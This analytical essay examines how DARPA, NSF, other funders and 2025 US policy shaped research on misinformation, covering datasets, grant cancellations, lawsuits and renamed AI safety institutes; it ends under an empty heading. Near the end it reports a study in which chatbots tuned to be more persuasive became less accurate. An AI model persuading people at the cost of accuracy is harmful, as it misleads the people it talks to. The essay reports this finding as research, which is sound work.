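DARPA's influence is clearest in the choice of language and topics, where its documents and the team's account agree. For the exclusion of American posts, the evidence is the team's statement that it was trying to match the programme's goal. The team doesn't explain that goal, but it may reflect restrictions on US defence agencies collecting information about Americans. Turek's example of a falsified story was about a protest in Washington over a domestic policy, so DARPA's idea of the threat covered more than the data it wanted.

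The country filter barely worked. Fewer than 2% of the tweets carried a location, and the team thinks Twitter probably let through every tweet without one. The dataset may therefore contain many American posts, which neither the sponsor nor the researchers intended.

The researchers chose to treat unchecked tweets as pristine, but DARPA's rules made that choice hard to avoid. The teams had to find their own training data, and Turek's plan called for an evaluation every eight months. At one minute per tweet, checking all 884,331 would take one person more than seven working years. The team could have used a smaller hand-checked dataset, but more training data generally improved the scores in its trials, so researchers competing on a leaderboard had good reason to prefer two million rough labels to a few thousand careful ones.

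SemaFor left out harm to readers from the start. Its characterisation task dealt with the intent behind an item, and its teams also had to rank items by malice, but neither task involved finding out whether anyone believed a falsehood or acted on it. A health agency would need to know that, though intelligence analysts sorting through suspicious material may not.

A reader of the later version of *Twitter-COMMs* might not realise how much of this the sponsor decided. The early version's abstract describes the work as an approach to a DARPA challenge. The later abstract doesn't mention DARPA and presents the three topics as examples of "domains of high public significance". The later version still credits the programme with the test data and acknowledges support from an industrial alliance at Berkeley and from the defence department, "including DARPA's LwLL, and/or SemaFor programs" (LwLL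 was another DARPA programme). Someone counting funding acknowledgements would learn that DARPA helped pay for a paper on misinformation, but not that the topics came with the challenge.

Twitter-COMMs was also only one part of SemaFor, so its gaps are not necessarily gaps in the whole programme. In *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, Cassani and Bautista report results from 111 evaluation tasks across text, images, audio and video.

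### After the contracts ended

NIST opened MediFor's tests to everyone in 2020. Entry was free, but NIST did not fund participants, and few took part. The leaderboard for manipulated images shows four entries from two teams, and the one for manipulated videos is empty. The evaluation has now finished, according to NIST's site. Unfunded groups had joined DARPA's speech contests, but researchers in media forensics had other tests available. By 2020, Facebook had released a dataset of more than 100,000 deepfake videos, while NIST's deepfake video test had just over 100.

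SemaFor's public contest, AI FORCE, had a narrower task than the programme. Entrants had to separate fully AI-generated images from authentic ones, according to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). "Authentic" included images edited without AI, so Iran's doctored missile photograph, the kind of image MediFor was meant to catch, would have counted as authentic. The narrower task followed a real change in the threat, since image generators had improved greatly, but it also excluded miscaptioned photographs.

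SemaFor ended in September 2024. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) reports that the agency signed an agreement in March 2025 with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, to continue the research. The institute took over AI FORCE and planned to award research grants at academic conferences. Two months later, Aptima (2025), which had led SemaFor's testing and evaluation, announced a DARPA contract to find commercial uses for the technology. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* suggests content moderation, newsrooms and election offices as possible markets. It also warns that attribution tools could flag legitimate content by mistake or provide an excuse for censorship.

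Twitter's terms allowed the Berkeley team to publish only the tweet IDs from Twitter-COMMs, so anyone who wants to reuse the dataset has to download the posts again and will lose any that are no longer available.

Former SemaFor contractors have since run new contests with the institute under the name SAFE. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes one on synthetic speech. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes another on video, which drew over 600 submissions from 12 teams in 90 days. The organisers released no test data and instead ran the teams' programs offline on clips from 13 video generators and 21 sources of real footage. The best programs did well on unaltered clips but noticeably worse after common changes such as resizing and recompression.

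Trapeznikov and colleagues also observe that new generators increasingly avoid the inconsistencies of meaning that detectors used to rely on. DARPA had hoped to exploit these inconsistencies in 2019. In Trapeznikov and colleagues' contest, a program had to label each clip "real" or "generated". The real clips included social media videos with text added on top, so genuine footage of a flood would count as real even if its caption named the wrong city.

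## Which kinds of misinformation were studied

DARPA's teams looked for altered images and mismatched captions, while other researchers used the word "misinformation" for vaccine rumours, election stories, faulty memories and much else. For *False memories to fake news* (2026), Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers with the word in their titles, abstracts or other catalogue details. They found 118 papers from 2011 and 3,380 from 2023. Scopus itself grew much more slowly over those years.

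### Papers and grants

NSF's grants increased too. According to Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research*, the agency made 419 awards that used the words "misinformation" or "disinformation" from 2015 to 2024, up from 50 in the previous decade. Until 2025, NSF supported the subject under presidents of both parties, making 174 of these awards during the first Trump administration (about 44 a year) and 207 under Biden (about 52 a year).

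The awards peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation* (Bainbridge, 2025) describes a March 2020 call for quick pandemic grants of up to $200,000 each, which NSF can award without outside review. One team tracked how false claims about the virus spread, and another tested how age affects people's understanding of risk. Researchers had an obvious reason to study such questions even without the grants, so the peak doesn't show that the funding came before their interest.

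NSF also paid for only a small part of the literature. In August 2025 Bainbridge found 303 publications containing the word "misinformation" in the agency's public repository. Scopus had 13,339 such papers from 2011 to 2023, so the NSF figure is equal to about 2% of that total. The repository is incomplete because NSF has been phasing in its open-access rules, but even if the true number were five times as high, NSF would have supported about one paper in nine.

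Many other funders were active. *The Past, Present, and Future of the US Information Integrity Field* (Jackson, 2025) describes the subject as a significant priority for Western governments, large foundations and technology companies from 2016 to 2024. Much of their money went to fact-checking and training, which may never produce an academic paper. There is no common record of all these grants, so nobody can calculate how many papers the field produced per dollar.

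### What a keyword search finds

Counts of NSF grants on misinformation differ between searches. Bainbridge found 314 grants across all years, 263 with "misinformation" in their abstracts and 73 with "disinformation", including 22 with both. Indicator found 419 in a single decade. The two searches may have covered different parts of the record or counted awards shared between universities differently.

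A larger problem is that applicants may relabel existing work in the funder's terms. NSF's cybersecurity programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, named the spread of misinformation as a priority in its 2020 call and included it again in 2023. Indicator warns that its count is a coarse measure for this reason. One of the misinformation grants that NSF cancelled in 2025 was for teaching materials about AI and merely had the word "misinformation" in its abstract.

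About half of the academic papers that Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found were not closely linked to any other paper in the set by shared authors, and many of these also used the word "misinformation" only in passing. One was a review of heart disease prevention that described misinformation about nutrition and exercise as widespread. The oldest publication in Bainbridge's NSF search is a study of the Arab Spring that used the word in one sentence, about officials spreading falsehoods on Twitter.

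The meaning of "misinformation" has also changed. In the 1950s the word appeared mostly in medicine, where it could refer to quack diets or to a blood sugar test that misled doctors. From the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and others studied the "misinformation effect", in which misleading details heard after an event alter people's memory of it. In a well-known experiment, people who had seen a stop sign later remembered a yield sign.

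This research became important in American courts during the "Satanic panic" of the 1980s and 1990s, when prosecutors charged innocent people with ritual child abuse. Some of the evidence came from therapists who claimed to recover lost memories, and some from children whom police had asked leading questions. Loftus was a prominent sceptic of recovered memories. In the papers Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues collected, words such as "children", "memory" and "recall" were characteristic of the years before 2016, and "social media", "pandemic" and "fake news" of the years after.

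Loftus's branch of the field stayed about the same size, so nearly all the growth was in research that used "misinformation" in its newer sense. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues argue that this newer research was still based on the older model, in which a person encounters a false statement and comes to believe it. They think a field with different origins might have focused on how social media companies make money or design their products.

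The evidence for this inheritance is suggestive. Few of the newer papers cite Loftus's group directly, and the argument relies partly on shared ideas, such as an interest in how people form beliefs. The common task method requires separate items with right answers, so it would have pushed computer scientists towards labelling posts one at a time even if they had never heard of Loftus.

### Computing, psychology and education at NSF

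Bainbridge traced the 303 NSF publications to the grants that supported them. The table shows the totals of his figures for the main parts of the agency.

| Part of NSF | Grants | Total cost of grants | Publications using the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 153 | $116.3 million | 172 |
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 52 | $21.1 million | 70 |
| Education | 22 | $26.5 million | 26 |
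| All others | 31 | $64.5 million | 35 |

The grants total $228.4 million, which is far more than NSF spent on misinformation, because it includes the full amount of every grant that led to even one paper using the word. Three awards account for 28% of the total. One supports data analytics in Arkansas, another deals with coastal hazards, and the third built a wireless research network in Salt Lake City. The wireless project is included because it led to a paper on using misinformation as a defence, by sending false signals to confuse eavesdroppers.

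The number of grants is a better guide, and computing received almost three times as many as the social sciences. Computing researchers usually treated misinformation as a property of statements that software could find or answer. For example, a $1.1 million project on vaccines aimed to generate questions and answers to fill gaps in people's knowledge. One of the project's papers sorts concerns about vaccines into a taxonomy and defines misinformation as factually incorrect statements about them.

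Psychologists were more interested in the person reading the statement. NSF gave $423,866 to a project by Bertram Gawronski of the University of Texas at Austin on why some people are more susceptible to misinformation than others. The project used signal detection, a method that measures the ability to tell true from false separately from a general readiness to believe. If one reader believes 80% of true headlines and 60% of false ones, and another believes 40% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, they are equally good at telling the two apart by the usual signal detection measure, but the first is more inclined to believe headlines in general. A campaign that made the first reader more suspicious would reduce belief in both false and true headlines.

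In NSF's graduate education division, misinformation was mostly a topic for students to learn about. The division's grants tended to pay for courses in computer science and related subjects, and the largest provided $3.4 million to renew a cybersecurity training project. The measure of success there might be the number of graduates who take security jobs, which does not show how many people believe a false claim.

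Under an earlier NSF grant, R. Kelly Garrett and Brian Weeks studied systems that flag false political claims as people read them. They compared immediate corrections with corrections that came after a short, distracting task. The immediate ones worked slightly better overall, but only among people already inclined to reject the claim. Such findings can be a useful check on work in computer science, where researchers could build a fast and accurate detector that did little for the people most likely to be misled.

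### Why detection came first in computing

*Decoding the Sociotechnical Dimensions of Digital Misinformation* (Puska, Baroni and Pereira, 2024) reviewed 788 computer science papers from 1993 to 2020. Machine-learning detection was the most common solution that researchers proposed. The review sorts 217 papers under detecting false claims from their meaning, 96 under detection from features such as sentence structure or altered pixels, and 106 under automated fact-checking, which together make up 53% of the papers. Only 57 papers, or 7%, were mainly about social aspects of the problem, such as people's values, culture and relationships.

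Even the studies that included social features usually reduced them to things a program can count. A system might estimate a person's credibility from account age and follower count, without any information about what that person's community already believes.

The detectors also differed in what they were built to detect. Puska and colleagues found 24 terms for types of false information, some of which researchers used inconsistently. Some researchers counted satire as "fake news" while others reserved the term for deliberate deception, so their accuracy scores for "fake news detection" aren't comparable. The review also found only 20 papers that offered datasets, 12 of them in English.

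The review covers only computer science, so it was bound to find more software than a review of psychology would. It also covers work only up to the first half of 2020 and doesn't examine who funded it. Its results are consistent with funders wanting detectors, but computer scientists also had their own reasons to build them. They could start with a few thousand labelled posts, measure their progress with a score, and publish the results.

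### Counting links and headlines

Researchers who wanted to measure how much misinformation circulates, rather than detect single items, needed a method that worked on millions of posts. As a shortcut, many counted links to websites on a list of unreliable ones. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues object that this method misses every false claim without a link and assumes that everything on an unreliable site is false. They point out that professional propagandists have long advised against telling lies that people can discover, so the most skilful deception may consist largely of true statements.

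Some researchers who use the shortcut admit its faults but defend it as the only affordable way to monitor a platform in time to be useful. Newer tools may weaken this defence. HIIG's *Who spreads disinformation* describes two studies of German politicians in which language models extracted claims from posts, TikTok videos and television programmes, then compared them with a database of fact-checks. This method can find false claims made without a link. But it finds only claims that fact-checkers have already examined, so what researchers can count is limited by which subjects fact-checkers choose and, indirectly, by the choices of the donors who support them.

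Technology companies may also have influenced which questions received attention. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them or collaborated with their employees in the previous three to five years, depending on the journal's disclosure rules. Fewer than half of the papers with such ties disclosed them.

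The researchers then grouped the papers by shared references. Industry ties were unusually common among papers on how people share misinformation, many of which described experiments with false news headlines, but rare among papers on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that looked for the problem in their users rather than their products.

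The pattern doesn't show that companies caused the difference, because they may have chosen to work with people who already studied headlines. The most common tie was a past collaboration, not a grant. The groups were also small, with 31 to 82 papers each, and the funding records were incomplete. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academic editors, public sources had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors. If researchers in one group were more likely to leave funding out of the public record, the true difference between the groups could be larger or smaller.

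### Whose misinformation?

Most of this research was about the United States and Europe. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An interdisciplinary information and democracy science?* (2025) analyzes citations, co-authorship and funding in disinformation research. Its preliminary results show that the American academic tradition and the study of American media and politics strongly influence the field, while scholars from poorer regions remain marginal. Funding patterns seem to reinforce this imbalance.

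In *What counter-disinformation funders got wrong*, Ong and Jackson (2026) criticise the field on behalf of the Global South, a loose term for the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. They argue that mainstream research and its "tech-first" solutions have little to do with local priorities, and that the funding has increased donors' power over the local organisations that do the work.

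The paper draws on a project from 2022 to 2024 with over 100 activists, policy experts and researchers, who came from 13 countries according to UMass Amherst's *GloTech releases new report*. Ong and Jackson describe part of the project in an essay in Carnegie Endowment's *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (2026). They held three workshops for 93 people, interviewed 17 leading members of coalitions against election disinformation and received 25 replies to a follow-up survey.

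The essay describes a legal watchdog preparing for an election. Its foreign donors push it towards fact-checking and media literacy, although its expertise is in the law. They also require it to share data through a cumbersome tool that takes money and training to use. Other groups in the coalition do similar work for the same audience. After the election the donors lose interest, and the watchdog may have to lay off staff even if the donors consider the project a success.

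Participants wanted more money for investigating who orders and pays for disinformation, holding politicians and platforms to account, and talking with communities outside the big cities. "Funders are obsessed with tools that are scalable," one of them said. A donor that requires regular numbers can count the posts a dashboard monitors far more easily than it can measure the trust built over a year of village meetings.

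Donors who ask for rigorous evidence can make the imbalance worse. Ong and Jackson cite a 2023 review of 155 studies of measures against disinformation, more than 80% of which took place in the Global North. If donors pay only for methods that such studies support, they will fund methods developed for American and European audiences. Local groups elsewhere then can't produce evidence for their own methods, because they have no money to test them.

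The complaint about priorities extends to foreign propaganda. *Funders keep missing disinformation's real battleground* (Angelo, 2026), a column on the paper, quotes a Brazilian participant who said that work on Chinese and Russian influence "would probably be 73rd on my list". Angelo, an editor in the Philippines, argues that the main threats there are local politicians' troll networks and commercial click farms.

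Reuters revealed in 2024 that the US military secretly ran at least 300 fake accounts in the Philippines during the pandemic to discredit a Chinese vaccine. A grant programme on the influence of hostile authoritarian states would have excluded that campaign, even though it spread health misinformation about one of the few vaccines Filipinos could get at the time.

### How well the criticism holds up

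Ong and Jackson's evidence shows what a network of experienced people thought, but not how common their experiences were. The project aimed to challenge collaborations led from the Global North, so people who were satisfied with their donors had less reason to join. The participants' accounts also don't show what share of grants went to technical tools, or what local groups would have done with unrestricted money. Fact-checking and media literacy, two of the main targets of the criticism, are not high technology, and the main objection to them is that donors chose them from abroad.

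Many activists in the Philippines felt pushed into fact-checking, which wasn't their speciality and made them compete with their peers. In Brazil, groups formed more varied partnerships, including with Greenpeace and advertising reform campaigners, and reached wider audiences. During the 2022 election they also worked with the country's electoral court, which acted decisively against false claims, according to a summary published by the Social Science Research Council.

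This supports the case for letting local groups choose, but the two countries differ in many ways besides their donors. The Global South also has no single set of priorities for donors to adopt, and Brazil's approach wouldn't suit everyone there. Participants from Thailand and India doubted that working so closely with a court was wise, and governments in several Asian and African countries have used laws against "fake news" to restrict the press.

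Another essay in the Carnegie Endowment collection describes disinformation that is hard to classify as either foreign or local. Janjira Sombatpoonsiri, who studies online propaganda in Southeast Asia, writes about Filipino influencers who spread pro-China stories for money, or to help the former president Rodrigo Duterte in domestic disputes. A donor would miss these influencers if it tracked only accounts run from Beijing, but ignoring China altogether would hide the source of some of their material and perhaps some of their income.

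Some donors had already heard these complaints and had even funded people who made them. The National Endowment for Democracy, a US donor, published Ong (2021) in *Building Comprehensive Approaches to Combating Disinformation in Illiberal Settings*. According to UMass Amherst, that essay describes an ambivalent and sometimes discordant relationship between foreign supporters and local groups. Luminate, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Open Society Foundations funded the later project, with Luminate giving $365,000, according to UMass Amherst's *Communication's Jonathan Corpus Ong and Wayne Xu Lead a Network Grant*. Canada's International Development Research Centre supported a survey of groups working against false information across the Global South, as Stellenbosch University's *Resisting Information Disorder in the Global South* reports.

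These examples show that not all donors ignored local views, though paying for a critique is much cheaper than changing a grants programme. Preferences also differ between funders in the same country. *40 million euros to combat online disinformation* (2026) reports that Germany's research ministry announced eleven projects in March 2026, focusing particularly on AI and deepfakes, with some work on media literacy. The German Research Foundation is paying philosophers, linguists and lawyers, as well as computer scientists, to reconsider what disinformation is, in a programme described in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Rethinking Disinformation*.

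### Is misinformation one thing?

Some critics doubt that "misinformation" is a coherent subject, because the term has so many meanings. The 150 academics polled in *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and colleagues, 2023) defined it as false and misleading information, but disagreed about whether intent matters and what exactly counts. The future direction they agreed on most was collecting more data outside the United States, so many academics in the field shared at least that part of Ong and Jackson's criticism.

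The disagreement affects what researchers recommend. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues describe a dispute between psychologists over how to correct false beliefs. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues advised against corrections that directly challenge people's worldviews. Ira Hyman and Madeline Jalbert replied that worldviews are central to the problem. Avoiding such challenges makes sense for a witness who misremembers a road sign, because the memory can be corrected without changing the witness's politics. It is harder to defend for a voter who believes a false story because it fits the voter's other beliefs.

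Definitions can also reverse a study's main conclusion. *Misinformed about misinformation* (Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw, 2024) compares two well-known works. Ceren Budak and colleagues used a narrow definition based on false claims from unreliable clickbait sites, and concluded that the average person sees very little misinformation. Yochai Benkler and colleagues included extremely partisan material from mainstream and alternative outlets, and described a much larger problem. Suppose, for illustration, that someone reads 1,000 news items a month, of which three come from clickbait sites and another 80 are extremely partisan. Misinformation makes up 0.3% of this person's reading by the narrow definition and 8.3% by the broad one.

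A company that wants to avoid regulation can cite the first figure without misquoting it, and a government that wants to justify a large programme can do the same with the second.

Pasquetto and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly what content and process they studied, and how far the findings apply to other content and processes. They say researchers should also describe the local conditions that helped the content spread, and explain why they consider the content misleading and its audience misled. They want the field to ask when and how misinformation affects particular groups, instead of whether it affects society in general.

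This wouldn't settle every argument, since two researchers can describe the same post precisely and still disagree about whether it misleads anyone. Readers may also generalise from a narrow study even if its title is carefully worded, and very specific studies are harder to combine. But the proposal would take little effort, and other fields already use broad terms this way. Cancer researchers can all use the word "cancer" because they also specify in their papers which tumour they studied.

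Under this rule, the Berkeley team might have described Twitter-COMMs as a dataset of tweets on three subjects, some with pictures from other tweets. That description is more accurate than "misinformation", but someone searching a database for that word would no longer find Twitter-COMMs.

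## What happened when governments dropped a category

In 2025, American researchers who had used the word "misinformation" in their grant abstracts risked losing their grants, whereas leaving the word out of a paper may lose a researcher some readers.

### From an executive order to a web page

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025). In it, he accuses the previous administration of pressing social media companies to suppress speech it disliked, on the pretext of fighting misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, which usually means accurate information taken out of context to mislead people. The order bars federal agencies from using taxpayers' money for conduct that "would unconstitutionally abridge the free speech of any American citizen", but it doesn't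 mention research or grants.

NSF applied the order to research three months later. In the frequently asked questions below its online statement of priorities, NSF (2025) said it would not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans in a way that advances a preferred narrative. The statement itself, which NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, signed on 18 April, dealt mainly with efforts to widen participation in science and did not mention misinformation.

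The order covers conduct that would violate the Constitution, whereas NSF's answer covers research that somebody could use to infringe speech. NSF's test is much wider, since almost any finding about why people believe false claims might help a government silence those people. NSF's wording could also be read more narrowly, as excluding only tools for suppressing speech. But elsewhere on the page, NSF listed "misinformation/disinformation" among the types of award it had ended. One such award funded Bertram Gawronski's psychological study of who is susceptible to false claims.

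NSF had started to drop the word "misinformation" before Trump took office. According to Bainbridge, its cybersecurity programme had named misinformation as a priority until 5 December 2024, when it published a new call, under a new name, without that word or any like it. Bainbridge thinks politics played a part. The timing, a month after the election, fits that explanation, but programmes also revise their calls for ordinary reasons.

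### Counting the cancelled grants

NSF began cancelling grants on the day it published the policy but did not say how many concerned misinformation. Indicator and Bainbridge each tried to count them. Other totals cover grants on every subject. *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards*, by Miller and Zimmer, reports one from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office. NSF's acting director gave another in a sworn statement, which federal judge John Cronan quotes in his 2025 ruling in *New York v. National Science Foundation*.

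| Count | Date in 2025 | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 grants, $24.5 million | Late April | Misinformation grants | Indicator's messages to researchers |
| 68 awards | List of 23 May | Cancelled awards that use "misinformation" or "disinformation" | Bainbridge's search of abstracts |
| 402 awards, $233 million | 18 April | All subjects | A DOGE post on X |
| 1,665 awards | 28 May | All subjects | NSF's sworn statement |
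| 1,752 awards | 23 May | All subjects | NSF's public list |

Indicator searched NSF's database and found 136 grants, worth $93.9 million, that the policy might affect. It wrote to every lead researcher and heard back from 28. From the replies and public posts, it confirmed that NSF had ended at least 25 grants, worth $24.5 million. Researchers had already spent most of that money, leaving about $7.5 million that NSF could take back. Because only a fifth of the researchers had replied, Indicator expected the true loss to be four or five times as large, or roughly $30 million.

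Bainbridge worked later and didn't depend on replies from researchers. Of the 314 awards he had found by searching abstracts, he identified 68 as cancelled. Most of the rest had already finished. His count suggests that Indicator's multiplier was too high, since four or five times 25 would be 100 to 125 grants. Researchers who had just lost a grant probably had more reason to answer a journalist than those who hadn't. If the average unspent sum was the same, 68 grants would have had about $20 million left.

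Neither count shows how many grants NSF ended because they dealt with misinformation. For example, one cancelled project used AI to detect false or biased health information that disproportionately hurts minority groups. NSF was also ending grants on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), so it could have cancelled the project because of either subject.

The 68 awards make up about 4% of NSF's public list. Much of the rest concerned education. By 21 May the list included 800 grants from the STEM education directorate, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations as Layoffs and Closure of Division of Equity*. Nearly 200 grants were part of a general termination of Harvard University's funding. The two official totals differ, and Cronan reports both without explaining why.

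### A category in reverse

Casey Fiesler, who studies information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, had three NSF grants and thought the one on AI literacy was "totally safe". NSF cancelled it more than a year early and gave her no specific reason. She told Miller and Zimmer she suspected the reason was the word "misinformation" in the abstract. This is probably the grant for AI teaching materials that Indicator cited as a sign that the selection was crude.

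Fiesler's explanation is a guess, but it fits NSF's account of its methods. The acting director swore that staff had found awards "through keywords searches and analytics", and that an internal panel had reviewed awards against the agency's priorities. On its web page, NSF told applicants who asked which words to avoid that "There is not a list of words." Both statements could be true if staff used words to find awards and people then judged them. In that case, someone reviewed a project to teach the public about AI and decided that it no longer matched the agency's priorities.

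A keyword search is a simple classifier, and it makes the same two kinds of error as the misinformation detectors described earlier. It flags projects that only mention the word, and it misses projects on the same problem that use other words. House Democrats said that Senator Ted Cruz's office had made a mistake similar to the first in an October 2024 report on 3,483 "questionable" NSF projects, by misreading terms such as "biodiversity" as references to DEI.

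Funding for research on doctored images shows how much the label could matter. Indicator found at least two cancelled NSF grants for technology to confirm that images and videos are authentic. A month after NSF began the cancellations, DARPA gave Aptima a contract to find commercial uses for DARPA's media forensics tools. The executive order applied to both agencies. DARPA's military reason for the work may explain the difference, but so may the name it had given its programme, Semantic Forensics.

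When NSF's calls named misinformation as a priority, applicants had an incentive to use the word even if it described only a small part of their project. By 2025 the same word in an abstract could put the project on a list for review. A funder that drops a category therefore also cuts work that had little to do with the harm, and the researchers most at risk include those who had relabelled their projects to match its priorities.

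### The censorship dispute

Republicans in Congress had objected to this kind of research for more than a decade. In 2014 Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee, attacked a $919,917 grant to a team at Indiana University that tracked how ideas spread on Twitter. Smith said the government should not pay to limit free speech. The team later reported it had been the first to find evidence of organised campaigns by fake grassroots movements and automated accounts.

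The critics made their most detailed case in a February 2024 interim staff report for the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. The staff focused on Track F, NSF's topic on trust and authenticity in communication, and on four of the teams it funded: the nonprofit Meedan and groups at the University of Michigan, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and MIT. They argued that NSF was paying for AI tools that would let platforms suppress lawful speech on a scale human moderators could not manage. The First Amendment prevents the government from removing such speech itself, so in their view it was paying others to make removal easier.

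The staff's best evidence came from the researchers' own documents. In notes for a pitch to NSF, the Michigan team said its service would help platforms by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The staff also objected that the MIT team had described groups such as veterans and rural Americans as especially likely to be misled. Cruz later called misinformation research "taxpayer funded censorship".

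The courts have not settled whether the wider federal effort was unlawful. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to officials' contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not rule on whether those contacts amounted to censorship. Fitzhenry's *What Does an Executive Action Add to the First Amendment?* (2025) presents Trump's order as an attempt to correct a wrong that the Court had declined to address.

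Researchers replied that they had no power to remove anything. Indicator, whose writer used to work in content moderation, reviewed the cancelled projects and found none that appeared to work directly with a platform to take down posts. It added that platforms have a First Amendment right to decide what they carry. Some of the projects might have appealed to the critics. One team was auditing fact-checkers for bias, another was studying how people answer hateful or false posts with speech of their own, and a third wanted to build assessments of online freedom. The website for Community Notes, the X feature that lets users add context to posts, quotes several NSF-funded misinformation scholars, and NSF cancelled a grant held by at least one of them.

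Lisa Fazio, who lost a grant on how repetition makes false claims more believable, said other scientists had rigorously reviewed all the cancelled work. A former NSF programme director makes the same argument in *I oversaw rigorous review of NSF-funded research on misinformation*, and describes projects the money paid for, such as guides to drawing clearer scientific graphics and a study of how influencers talk about a vaccine given in pregnancy.

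Peer review is a good answer to the charge that the research was propaganda, but it doesn't settle whether the government should pay for tools to moderate political speech. Reviewers judge whether a tool is likely to work, and they often come from the same field as the applicants. Not every misinformation grant went through outside review, either. Of the 22 awards mentioning disinformation that Bainbridge traced to NSF's cybersecurity programme, 11 were urgent or exploratory grants, which NSF can make without that review.

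The teams' lack of power to remove posts is also only a partial answer, because the House staff were worried about platforms using the tools, and a team can help a company remove posts without removing any itself. But the staff's evidence was about a few teams building software for moderation and fact-checking. That evidence was no reason to cancel a study of repetition and belief, or Marshall Van Alstyne's research at Boston University on incentives for people to check their sources, which appears in The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025).

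NSF could have stopped funding moderation tools and kept funding the psychology research. On 18 April it did cancel two Track F agreements worth $5 million each, but both teams had already received the full amount.

### What the courts restored

NSF refused to hear appeals, saying there was nothing to dispute because it wasn't accusing anyone of breaking the rules. Researchers, associations and states went to court instead, mostly over grants on other subjects.

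The case that restored the most NSF grants began at the University of California. In June 2025 a district judge ordered three agencies to reinstate grants to the university's researchers that the agencies had ended because of Trump's orders on DEI or by form letter without a specific explanation. NSF reinstated 114 awards by the end of the month but did not say how many involved misinformation.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld only half of that order in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). The judges reversed the protection for grants ended by form letter because, under an August 2025 Supreme Court ruling, claims for grant money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. They kept the protection for the DEI grants, reasoning that a government may stop funding a programme but may not end grants within an existing programme because it dislikes the views they express. The Supreme Court declined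 to hear the case on 16 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

The researchers had challenged eight executive orders, but not the one on censorship. A misinformation grant ended by form letter therefore lost its protection unless it also counted as a DEI grant. It isn't clear how the court's reasoning would apply to misinformation. The judges considered DEI a perspective and not a neutral topic. Misinformation looks more like a topic, since people of any politics can study it. But NSF singled out research that aims to combat misinformation, and said such research could advance "a preferred narrative", which sounds like an objection to a viewpoint.

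Other plaintiffs have had mixed results. In August 2025, Cronan refused to restore grants in 16 states, also because the claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Teachers' and researchers' associations failed to win an injunction in Washington that September, but in March 2026 the judge let part of their case proceed. The case concerns about 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). Both sides were still filing arguments in late summer, and the court had granted no relief, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*.

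A July 2026 ruling in Massachusetts may be more useful to misinformation researchers. *Federal judge sides with states in grant funding dispute* (Knapp, 2026) reports that Judge Indira Talwani ruled for 24 states, finding that agencies cannot end grants solely because their priorities have changed since the award. NSF gave that reason in its letters. But the states sued over many kinds of federal funding, and a general ruling does not by itself restart a particular laboratory's project.

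### New names for AI safety

Governments also revised their official AI safety categories in 2025, mainly by changing names and remits. On 14 February the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its parent department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The department also announced a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. A few months earlier, the institute had listed AI-generated misinformation among possible subjects for its systemic safety grants.

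The government narrowed the institute's remit but later promised it additional money. The institute also still published research on a subject close to misinformation. In December 2025 *Science* published a study by researchers from the institute and several universities in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A study of that size takes many months, so some of the work may predate the institute's new name.

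American officials went further in their stated policy. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations.

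The plan did not itself change NIST's text, and its effect depends partly on which documents NIST revises. The recommendation names only the framework, but NIST deals with misinformation more directly in a 2024 companion guide to generative AI, which lists "information integrity" as one of 12 risks. If NIST edited only the framework, a company using the guide as a checklist would still find the category there.

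The renamed US centre soon began to measure false statements under a different heading. In September 2025 it reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. Building such a test takes the same steps as building a misinformation benchmark. The government had dropped the general category but kept a version limited to a foreign adversary's falsehoods.

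### What became of the research

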